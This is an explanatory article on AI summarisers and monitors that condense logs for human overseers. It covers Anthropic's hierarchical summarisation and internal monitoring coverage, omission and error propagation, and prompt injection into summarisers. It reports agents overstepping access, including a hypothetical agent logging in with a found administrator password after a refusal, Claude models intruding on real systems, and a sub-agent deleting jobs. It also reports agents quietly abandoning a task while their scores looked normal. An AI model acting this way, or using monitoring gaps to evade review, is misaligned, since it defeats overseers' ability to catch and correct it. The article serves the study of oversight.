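# AI Summarisers and Aggregators in Human Oversight: Robustness to Faulty and Misleading Components

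## How AI condenses records for human overseers

AI summarisers and aggregators are programs, mostly language models, that turn the records of other AI systems into reports short enough for a person to read. A company that runs an AI system at scale keeps logs of users' requests, the model's answers and its use of tools. Overseers need to catch problems in these logs, such as a customer using the model for fraud or the model deleting files it wasn't asked to touch. No team can read more than a small fraction of the logs, so overseers increasingly read other models' reports on them.

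An *oversight pipeline* is the chain from raw records (logs, transcripts, model outputs) through AI processing to a human who decides. A *summariser* is a model that shortens one long record. An *aggregator* combines many summaries, reports or verdicts into one. It may be another language model or a fixed rule, such as raising an alarm when two of three monitors do. Most pipelines also contain a *classifier*, a model that labels text, for instance as "harmless" or "needs review". A *component* is any part of the pipeline that can fail, including the records, since a log can be incomplete or false before any model processes it.

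### Too much to read

In one channel at the AI developer Anthropic, about 50,000 contractors who supply human feedback held roughly 133 million exchanges with the company's models between May 2025 and April 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures. A person who spent one minute reviewing each exchange would need 2.2 million hours, or about 1,100 working years.

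Serious events can go unread for months in large volumes of records. During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in three incidents. By Anthropic's account, the earliest activity dates to April 2026. The company found the incidents only when it reviewed past transcripts, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office in the US House of Representatives put the review at 141,006 runs and asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones, a question nobody can answer by reading the runs one at a time.

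The need to condense records for human overseers grows as models do more work without supervision. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considers the danger that a model might sabotage the organisation it works in. It calls serious impact "highly plausible" if models routinely run significant technical workflows with very little human oversight, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on how well people monitor them.

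### Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer. The company expected spam and fraud, as well as kinds of misuse it could not list in advance. The usual safeguard at the time was a classifier that scored each prompt or answer for harm. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained why such classifiers were not enough in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post from Anthropic's safeguards team.

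Some harms are visible only across many interactions. A request to click a button on a web page may come from a developer testing the page or from a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements for money. A few hundred such requests in a row may reveal which it is, but a single one doesn't. A classifier also tends to find only the harms its developers trained it to detect. Having people read everything it doesn't flag would raise privacy concerns and be impractical at this scale.

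Their method starts with single interactions. A summariser reads the user's full prompt and the model's full output, including any images, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and metadata such as the languages involved. A 300-token summary of a 200,000-token interaction is less than 0.2% of the original length.

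Hundreds of summaries this short fit into one context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. An aggregator, also a language model, then turns a batch of them, typically all from one user, into a usage report. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The citations allow *drill-down*, which means tracing a statement in the report back to the raw record it is based on.

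Overseers need a way to choose which reports to read. Sumers and colleagues therefore defined several harm tiers in the summariser's instructions, with examples of each, and had the model attach a harm classification to each report. The classification determines which reports a human reviews. Unless someone also samples the rest, no person sees a report labelled harmless, so the label is the only oversight for most users.

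The instructions also tell the model to flag overtly harmful use that fits none of the definitions. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the specification had not covered. Apart from activity by known red-teamers (people who deliberately misuse a system to test it), the worst behaviour the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

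### Checking the summaries

All of this depends on the interaction summaries, so members of the safeguards team compared a sample of them, drawn from both internal red-teaming and real use, with the original prompts and outputs. Raters judged whether each summary was free of invented content, which Sumers and colleagues call accuracy. A more exact word is *faithfulness*, which means that the record supports every statement in the summary. Raters also judged *completeness*, which means that the summary includes everything in the record that bears on the overseer's decision.

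The raters answered on a four-point scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No". "Mostly" meant minor deficiencies, "Partially" meant major ones, and "No" meant misleading content or critical gaps. Summaries rated "Mostly" or better counted as good enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in use then, 96% passed on accuracy and 98% on completeness.

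These scores are good, and the raters could check the summaries against the originals. But the raters belonged to the team that built the system, and the write-up gives percentages without the number of summaries rated. A completeness score also depends on what there was to leave out. If most of the sampled sessions were innocent, the high average mainly reflects summaries in which an omission would have mattered little. Small error rates also add up. If 4% of summaries fall short on accuracy, a usage report built from 300 of them relies on about 12 faulty ones.

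Usage reports were harder to check because they contain abstract inferences about a pattern of behaviour, which a rater cannot verify against a single transcript. The team instead checked them during its daily work. A reviewer first read the usage report and, if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, read the cited prompts and then a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations, and a model that has misidentified a pattern may well cite the interactions that seem to fit it.

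Sumers and colleagues found the usage reports "highly reliable" in practice but give no figure for that reliability. The procedure begins when a report looks bad, so it can expose a report that wrongly accuses a user, but a reviewer has no reason to open the transcripts behind a report that wrongly clears one.

### Monitoring inside Anthropic in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using hierarchical summarisation to monitor its own models' work inside the company. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, describes this monitoring in an appendix. The blogger thezvi quotes the appendix in condensed form in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and ai.rud.is tabulates its sampling rates.

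Two monitors, both Claude models, check logged traffic after the fact. One receives only the monitored model's output, including its written-out reasoning ("extended thinking"), while the other also receives the prompt. Coverage depends on whether the traffic comes from an agent scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands and use tools.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share covered |
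| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with extended thinking, most common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6, output only | all |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| Possibly impactful tool calls, most common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an extra sample | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

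The Opus 4.8 monitor also checks everything that the Opus 4.6 monitor flags. Overall coverage can't be calculated from the table because it doesn't give the volume of traffic in each row. The closest figure is from ai.rud.is, which states that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds pass through the prompt-and-output monitor at some point. The rates apply to most but not all internal users, and Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use, though it logs most of that traffic.

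Summarisation comes later in this 2026 pipeline than it did in 2025, when the summariser processed the interactions first and a harm label followed. Monitors flag suspicious material, a second stage filters out common sources of false positives, and a hierarchical summarisation tool then shows researchers the most concerning actions. The researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories (the full sequences of steps an agent takes on a task) by hand each week, looking for deception of users, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to escape observation, among other things.

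Anthropic concedes that the coverage has gaps which a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict, and it keeps the details out of the public version. In one incident involving such a gap, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of the sub-agents it launched deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. The company cannot confirm this, as ai.rud.is points out, and a better summariser would not have helped, because there is no record to check.

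The rates in the table have probably changed since. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agentic use of its frontier models.

The August report has received little outside scrutiny so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, assessed the section that includes the monitoring appendix. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they too were reading a report about the records.

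### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful case that raises no alarm, and a *false alarm* is a harmless case that raises one. *Accuracy*, the share of a classifier's verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when harm is rare. If 100 trajectories in a million are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate but misses all 100.

With the same invented numbers, a much better monitor might catch 90 of the 100 harmful trajectories and raise a false alarm on only 1% of the harmless ones. It would produce 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Researchers reading 50 trajectories a week would need almost four years to review them all. The number of flagged trajectories therefore has to be reduced before they reach a person, which is the purpose of Anthropic's second stage.

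According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's evaluations, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. In the invented example, that factor would reduce 9,999 false alarms to 54. If half of the true alarms were also discarded, 45 true alarms would remain, and the researchers would have 99 trajectories to read, which is two weeks' work. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are right, would rise from under 1% to 45%, while *recall*, the share of harmful cases that the pipeline catches, would fall from 90% to 45%.

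Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which cases are lost, and thezvi treats this as the central question. If the losses are more or less random, a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still get caught. Even at a 30% chance of detection each time, ten attempts give a 97% chance of catching at least one. If the losses follow a pattern, all ten may be missed for the same reason. A detection rate averaged over a test set does not distinguish random losses from patterned ones.

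### Kinds of fault

A *fault* is any deviation from what a component should deliver, whatever the cause. Engineers who build systems from unreliable parts often classify faults by form, because the form determines what the rest of the system receives.

A crashed component delivers nothing, which is the mildest fault if somebody notices the gap. Nobody noticed it in the channel for Anthropic's feedback contractors, where the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) traces the failure to a setting meant for internal testing, which switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. The empty log looked the same as one from working classifiers that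 had found nothing. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the retained conversations, and a manual check of the 62 it flagged, red-teaming aside, found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. The commentary recommends feeding the filters a known violation from time to time to see whether they react. Such a planted problem is called a *seeded fault*.

In an omission, the component keeps running but leaves something important out of its output. The same commentary describes an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent decided not to look for new techniques and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook, and others followed its lead. The researchers were tracking the work mainly through scores, datasets and summaries, and the scores still looked normal. Someone opened the notebook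 only after three days, prompted by a suspicion that progress was slow.

A false statement in a summary is a claim that the record contradicts or does not contain. For example, a summariser might report that an agent ran the tests and all of them passed, when the log shows no test run. Overseers can check such a claim by drilling down to the underlying record, but they have no claim to start from when the summary omits something.

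The last form is the *Byzantine fault*, in which a component may behave in any way, including the most damaging. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In their story, several generals have surrounded a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors. A traitor can split the loyal generals by telling one to attack and another to retreat. The counterpart in log review is a summariser that describes a thousand routine sessions accurately but reports no problem in the one session that matters. Byzantine faults include crashes, omissions and false statements, so a design that tolerates Byzantine faults also tolerates the others, though it usually needs more components.

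The same gap in a report can have quite different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a backup and the overseer, having read the summary, does not realise it. The summariser may have accidentally missed the deletion, which was one line in a log of 200,000 tokens. The summary may instead have a *slant*, a systematic lean in selection or emphasis that misleads without any false statement. For example, it might give three paragraphs to the work the agent completed and mention the deletion in half a line under housekeeping. The cause may also be an attack, in which a file the agent opened contained an instruction for any model processing the log to leave out the deletion, and the summariser followed it. This is *prompt injection*, text inside a record that a model follows as an instruction when it should only read it as data.

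The right remedy for a faulty summary depends on what caused the fault. If the first summary missed something by accident, a second summary of the same log has a fair chance of including it. A second summary helps much less against slant, because the same model will probably lean the same way again. An attacker picks the case in which the fault occurs, so an overseer can learn little about attacks from an error rate measured on ordinary traffic. The 96% and 98% that Sumers and colleagues measured are mostly evidence about accidental faults.

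## Errors and omissions, and how they pass through layers of summaries

A summary can mislead its reader even when nobody has tampered with the record and the summariser is following its instructions. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a nightly sales report. The agent's log runs to several thousand lines, including these five:

```
09:31  rewrote query; report time down from 41 to 6 minutes
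09:47  access to table "customers": refused
09:48  found administrator password in old configuration file
09:49  logged in as administrator; read 18,000 rows of "customers"
10:05  ran tests: 215 passed, 0 failed
```

Each summary in the table below has a different fault.

| Summary | Fault |
| --- | --- |
| The agent cut the report time from 41 to 6 minutes, and all 215 tests passed. When the system refused it access to the customer table, its supervisor approved the use of an administrator password from an old configuration file, and it read 18,000 rows. | Faithfulness: the log contains no approval |
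| The agent rewrote a query, which cut the report time from 41 to 6 minutes. All 215 tests passed. | Completeness: the administrator login is missing |
| By rewriting a single query, the agent made the report almost seven times faster, cutting the wait from 41 minutes to 6. All 215 tests passed. Minor steps included reading 18,000 customer rows as administrator, after a refusal, with a password from an old configuration file. | Emphasis: the most serious action comes last, as a minor step |

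A reviewer can catch the invented approval by checking each statement in the summary against the log. The second summary would pass that check because both of its sentences are true. The third would pass both that check and a check for completeness, but a busy overseer may well stop reading before the last sentence. A summariser that regularly treats risky actions as minor steps has a slant, even though nobody intended one.

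### Statements that the record does not support

Faithfulness is the easiest of these properties to measure by machine, because a program can compare each statement with the source. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, uses its own detector to rank language models. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, with instructions to use only information from the text. The articles range from news stories to technical manuals and run up to 32,000 tokens. The detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a *hallucination*, the common name for content that the source does not support.

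In results from shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, hallucinating in 3.3% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because developers have since released newer models and the hallucination detector makes errors. Hallucination rates rose as the articles became longer and more complex, and this trend is probably more durable than the numbers for each model. An agent's transcript can be several times longer than the longest article in this test.

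Other tests give very different rates because they count different things. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases and report what they found, a task closer to log review. It checked a sample of these findings for ones that were true but had too little support in the data the model had looked at. Most models produced none, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged about 4%. This count excludes false findings, so it is not a general error rate. The EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news and major accuracy problems in 20%. Many of those faults were missing or wrong attributions, which a summariser working from a single log has fewer chances to make.

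### Claims that grow broader

A summary can also distort a finding by broadening it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity from the conclusions (for example, turning a result about certain patients into a claim about patients in general), changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description of a result into a recommendation.

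One of the abstracts came from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Over 26 weeks, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease, in a sentence that did not mention the doses or the 26-week period.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero cut the odds by 76% compared with 0.7. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although the difference was close to significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with broad conclusions in 40 of 100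 summaries and 20 of the 100 abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with human experts who had summarised 100 medical articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. A short summary can therefore avoid overgeneralising, though these experts were writing for other experts, and a press office might have done worse.

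The study's error rates may not hold for current models reading logs, because it tested its newest models in March 2025 and counts a change of tense as an error even where the original article's researchers might have accepted it. This type of error still matters to overseers. A model that reads "the agent asked before deleting files in 11 of 12 sessions" may write "the agent asks before deleting files", which omits the session where the agent did not ask. The next reader in a pipeline may be another model, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such unquantified claims differently.

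### Why omissions are harder to find

Some of the best evidence on completeness comes from medicine. Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes" to turn consultation transcripts into clinical notes, which other people later rely on without hearing the conversation. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote for the same 142 consultations. Its panel verified 618 faults, or roughly 265 distinct errors after a model grouped the repeats. About 31% of the notes contained at least one fault. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

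In three earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) also names omission as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records.

The usual automatic check is an *LLM judge*, a second language model that compares the summary with the record and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one that lacked a known fact or contained an added or altered one. A judge scored both notes, and the researchers counted how often it gave the faulty note the lower score, which guessing would do half the time.

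Across eight designs, the judges correctly ranked the clean note above the faulty one in 79% to 94% of cases when the fault was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In practice, a judge is given a single note with no clean version to compare it with. When tested that way, the best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and having a program optimise the prompt did not make detection good enough to use. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs a judge of this kind commercially, and its judge did no better on omissions than the others.

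Fox and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives them no text to examine. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean notes, while another caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Neither could handle notes in which a fact was missing from its proper place but stated in full elsewhere.

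Two other methods start from the record. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much less probable a language model then finds the summary. The probability should drop sharply if the summary contains the original fact and change little if the summary omits it. In tests on a small model, Falcon-7B, this method scored 0.825 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.640 for the best method that looked only at the text. Lin and colleagues trained a model on older summaries by clinicians to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include. Their method lists the predicted sentences that an AI summary leaves out, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Applying the same idea to agent logs would require a collection of summaries by experts who had read the full logs.

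All of these checks need a standard for what is important. Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Two other models given a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.66 on a different set of details. Human summaries are not a reliable standard either. The team compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 7 per note in one dataset and 11 in the other. An overseer who wants complete summaries of agent logs therefore has to write down in advance which events count as serious.

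### Rare events and good averages

Suppose a summariser processes 10,000 sessions and 98% of its summaries are complete, the share that Anthropic's raters found in their sample. The other 200 omit something important. Suppose also that ten of the sessions contain a serious event, such as an agent copying private data to an outside server.

If omissions were random across sessions, the pipeline would lose 0.2 of the ten events on average and would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of keeping all ten. But because the ten sessions are only a thousandth of the total, the same 98% average is compatible with losing all ten events. In that case, the summariser would have produced complete summaries for 9,800 of the other 9,990 sessions, or 98.1%.

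Serious events may be harder than average for a summariser to keep. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on using language models to analyse software logs, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) point out that the most diagnostic events are often rare, noisy or buried among routine messages. The agent in the example above spent two lines on the administrator password and several thousand on ordinary work. On the other hand, a summariser with clear instructions to look for harm might keep serious events more reliably than trivial ones, in which case 98% would understate its performance on serious events. The average doesn't show whether serious events are kept more or less reliably than others.

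Even a large random sample may contain no serious events. If they occur in one session out of a thousand, a sample of 500 summaries will cover an average of 0.5 such sessions. Seeding faults gives the tester more cases, but it takes many to show that omissions are rare. If a tester plants 30 serious events and the summaries report all of them, the true omission rate could still be almost 10%, since a perfect result would occur about 5% of the time at that rate. Lowering this upper bound to 1% takes about 300 planted events, all of them reported. The result also applies only to events like the ones the tester thought to plant.

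### Through three layers

Many pipelines summarise their own summaries. This technique predates its use in oversight. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to condense whole books. *BooookScore* (2023) describes the usual procedure, *hierarchical merging*. A program cuts the text into chunks that fit into the model's context window, and the model summarises each chunk. The model then merges as many consecutive summaries as fit into one prompt, and repeats this with the merged summaries until one is left.

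*Incremental updating* is an alternative method in which the model keeps one running summary and revises it after reading each new chunk. With 100 chunks, a fact from the first chunk goes through 99 revisions, and if each revision keeps it with probability 0.99, it reaches the final summary with probability 0.37. In hierarchical merging, if every merge combines ten summaries, the same fact goes through only three steps, one of summarising and two of merging.

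Even a few steps can lose a lot. Take a serious event in one session of an AI agent's work. The first summariser mentions it with probability 0.95. If it does, the aggregator that merges the session summaries into a report on one user keeps the event with probability 0.90. If it survives that step too, the model that merges the user reports into a weekly briefing keeps it with probability 0.90. The probability that the event reaches the overseer is

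0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695,

or about 0.77. Out of 100 such events, the three layers lose 5, 9.5 and 8.55 on average. If there are ten serious events in a week and each one's fate is independent of the others', the chance that all ten appear in the briefing is only 7%. For a single event to arrive with probability 0.95, each of the three layers would have to keep it with probability of about 0.983.

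These numbers are invented, but the calculation helps in deciding where to focus effort. Suppose the company runs two summarisers on each session and passes on anything that either mentions. If their omissions were independent, the first layer would keep the event with probability 0.9975. The overall probability would rise only from 0.77 to 0.81, because most of the loss happens during merging.

The probability that a later layer keeps a detail also depends on how the first summariser presented it. If the first summariser puts the administrator login in the opening sentence, the aggregator will probably keep it. If it lists the login under "minor steps", the aggregator, which may have to reduce 300 summaries to a page, is likely to drop it. Poor emphasis in one layer can therefore cause an omission in the next, even though the second model's choice was reasonable given the text it received.

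### What a later layer cannot restore

A stronger model further up the pipeline cannot recover omitted information if it sees only the summaries. For example, if an agent used the administrator password in one session but not in another, and the first layer produces the same summary for both, a model that sees only that summary cannot tell the sessions apart.

Information theory has a general result for this situation, the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the raw record, Y the summary, and Z a report that a model writes from the summary alone. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. It is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, usually in bits. The inequality is

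I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A reader cannot learn more about the record from the report than from the summary. This is because I(X;Y) is the sum of I(X;Z) and the information about the record that the summary would still give someone who already has the report. That second term can be zero but never negative.

In the three-layer example, suppose for simplicity that half of all sessions contain a serious event and that no layer ever invents one. Without any report, the overseer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given session contains such an event. The session summary provides 0.85 bits of information on that question, the user report 0.69 and the weekly briefing 0.57.

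Later layers are still useful despite the inequality. Three hundred summaries contain at least as much information as a one-page report based on them, but an overseer with ten minutes will learn more from the page. A capable aggregator can also detect that several summaries that look harmless individually together point to fraud. The evidence was already in the summaries, and the aggregator only made it easier to see.

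*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) applies this idea to systems in which one model compresses a text and another answers questions from the compressed version. It treats the first model as a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line, and estimates the mutual information between the original text and the compressed one. Across several model families and datasets, results depended most on the compressing model's family, then on its size, and least on the size of the answering model. A company that can afford only one strong model should therefore consider using it to compress the raw records rather than to produce the final answer.

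### Links back to the records

The inequality applies only if the later layer has access only to the summary. If an aggregator can open the original log, or an overseer can follow a citation to it, information from the record can reach the report without passing through the summary, and the limit no longer applies.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify hallucinations. Using legal documents and stories, they tested whether it helps to give the merging model relevant passages from the source. In some versions, the passages replaced the intermediate summaries. In others, the model used them as evidence for revising its text, or worked from summaries with citations to the source. With Llama 3.1 models, adding source passages consistently produced better results than ordinary hierarchical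 merging.

Links do little against omissions, because a summary that leaves out the administrator login has no link to lines 09:48 and 09:49. A person or a model might find those lines only by going back to the log for some other reason, such as a sampling audit, in which somebody reads a random selection of records regardless of their summaries. A program could also search every raw log for a fixed list of serious events, such as logins with administrator rights, and compare the hits with the summaries. That would catch only the events on the list, but it would not depend on the summariser having noticed them.

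### How false statements travel

Information that one summary omits is usually missing from the later ones too, but a false statement stays in the text, where the next model may remove it, repeat it or make it sound more certain. Suppose a log contains the line "3 tests failed, possibly a problem with the test server". This becomes "probably due to the test server" in the session summary, "failures caused by the test server" in the user report and "a known server problem" in the weekly briefing. Each change is small, but the overseer reads an unconfirmed explanation as fact.

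People also turn uncertain statements into definite ones. Fox and colleagues found that this was one of the recurring faults when they compared clinicians' notes with the transcripts. In one consultation, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied how small changes build up over many steps. They used texts of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. A model translated each text from English into another language and back, then repeated this on its own output for a total of 100 rounds. Another model split each new version into individual claims and checked them against the original.

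In one news story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After fifty rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation and there was an explosion. Every version was fluent, and a reader who saw only the last one would have had no reason to doubt it.

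The amount of distortion varied widely. Accuracy declined slowly when the second language was French and much faster when it was Thai. In the most complicated chain, which mixed two models and four foreign languages, by the tenth round the original text supported only about 5% of the claims. Accuracy also fell steadily when the models rephrased English texts without translating them. At a temperature close to zero, however, accuracy in the French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also reduced the distortion.

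These experiments overstate the danger for oversight pipelines in some ways. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the chains ran for a hundred rounds, whereas a pipeline has perhaps three or four layers. But the texts were much shorter than an agent's log, and the models did not have to decide what to leave out. The translation results are also directly relevant when users write in other languages, because a summariser that reads a conversation in Thai and reports on it in English is also translating.

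### Error cascades among agents

In *multi-agent systems*, several language models work on a task together and pass messages to one another. As in an oversight pipeline, one model's output often becomes the next one's input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six frameworks for building such systems by putting a single false statement into the first agent's instructions and measuring what share of the agents adopted it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did. Some of these systems included an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

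The researchers model the spread much like an epidemic. If each agent that accepts the error passes it on faster than the others correct it, the error takes over. An agent is more likely to accept the error when it hears it from several others at once, even if they all got it from the same source. An aggregator faces a similar problem when five summaries repeat a mistake from one faulty document. The experiment is a severe test, though, because agents usually treat their instructions as authoritative and would probably be quicker to question an error in an ordinary message.

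Errors can also shrink along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had three agents refine an answer in turn and tracked its unsupported claims. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, but factual consistency and overall quality also fell slightly at each handover. One possible reason is that agents damage a few sound claims when they delete doubtful ones. In an oversight pipeline, that damage could matter more than the reduction in unsupported claims, because the report of a serious event is often the most surprising claim in a summary and may look like the most doubtful.

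The two experiments are compatible because they use different starting errors and give the later agents different jobs. An agent told to refine an answer has a reason to question it, which an agent building on another agent's work mostly lacks. Whether an error grows or shrinks therefore has to be measured for each pipeline.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how each agent responds to errors in its input and combine these measurements to predict how susceptible the whole system is to errors. In tests with three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents, the predicted ranking of systems by susceptibility matched the observed ranking fairly well. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that predicted the outcome directly.

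The same approach could work for layers of summaries. A tester would insert a false statement into a batch of session summaries, record how often the aggregator repeats, strengthens or removes it, and then do the same at the next layer. Yu and colleagues found their measurements useful for choosing where to intervene, and a company could likewise use the results of this test to decide which layer should get access to the raw logs first.

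## Records that mislead the summariser

A better summariser can do little when the problem is in the record itself. A *misleading record* is one whose content leads a summariser, or the person who reads the summary, to a wrong conclusion about what happened. Someone may have written it to deceive, or it may mislead by accident.

Misleading records fall into five main kinds. The examples in the table are variations on the log of the agent that sped up a nightly sales report and, after a refusal, read 18,000 rows of customer data as administrator.

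| Kind of record | Example | Step it exploits | Can a perfectly faithful summary still mislead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded instruction (prompt injection) | The old configuration file tells any model reading it to leave out the administrator login | Summarising | Yes, by omission, though not by a false statement |
| Forged or altered entry | Someone deletes lines 09:48 and 09:49 | Logging | Yes, because the summary is true to a false record |
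| Self-serving account | The agent's closing note describes the login as "resolving an access problem" | Summarising, if the model relies on the note | Yes, if it repeats the note's description |
| Volume | The two lines sit among 40,000 others | Summarising | Yes, by omission |
| Scattered harm | The agent reads 60 customer rows a night for 300 nights | Aggregation | Yes, because each night's summary is accurate and looks harmless |

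Faithfulness alone is not enough in any of the five cases. Completeness would help against embedded instructions, self-serving accounts and volume, because a complete summary would mention the login, but it would not help against a forged log that no longer contains the login. With scattered harm, each night's summary may be complete, but the aggregator still has to connect the summaries.

### Instructions hidden in documents

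Prompt injection became widely known in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Lin (2025) recounts in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that job applicants soon hid instructions in their résumés to influence automated screening.

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were doing something similar with scientific papers, hiding instructions that human readers couldn't see but that a language model would process if a reviewer used one. Lin searched for more cases and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Most of the instructions only asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept the paper, but three also listed which strengths the model should stress and which trivial weaknesses it should mention. A model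 that followed such a list would write a slanted review that still appeared to contain criticism.

The true number of papers is probably higher, because authors could remove the instructions before making a paper public. One author planned to withdraw the manuscript, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this defence hard to believe, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that did not favour the paper.

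It isn't clear that these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which a model gave a paper a very high rating with or without the hidden text, and mentioned weaknesses despite an instruction not to. In Lin's own tests, hidden instructions had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for critical comments. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews other controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported. In one study that Lin cites, the average score rose from 5.34 to 7.99. Asking a summariser to look for problems may partly protect it, but the crude instructions in the 18 papers are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

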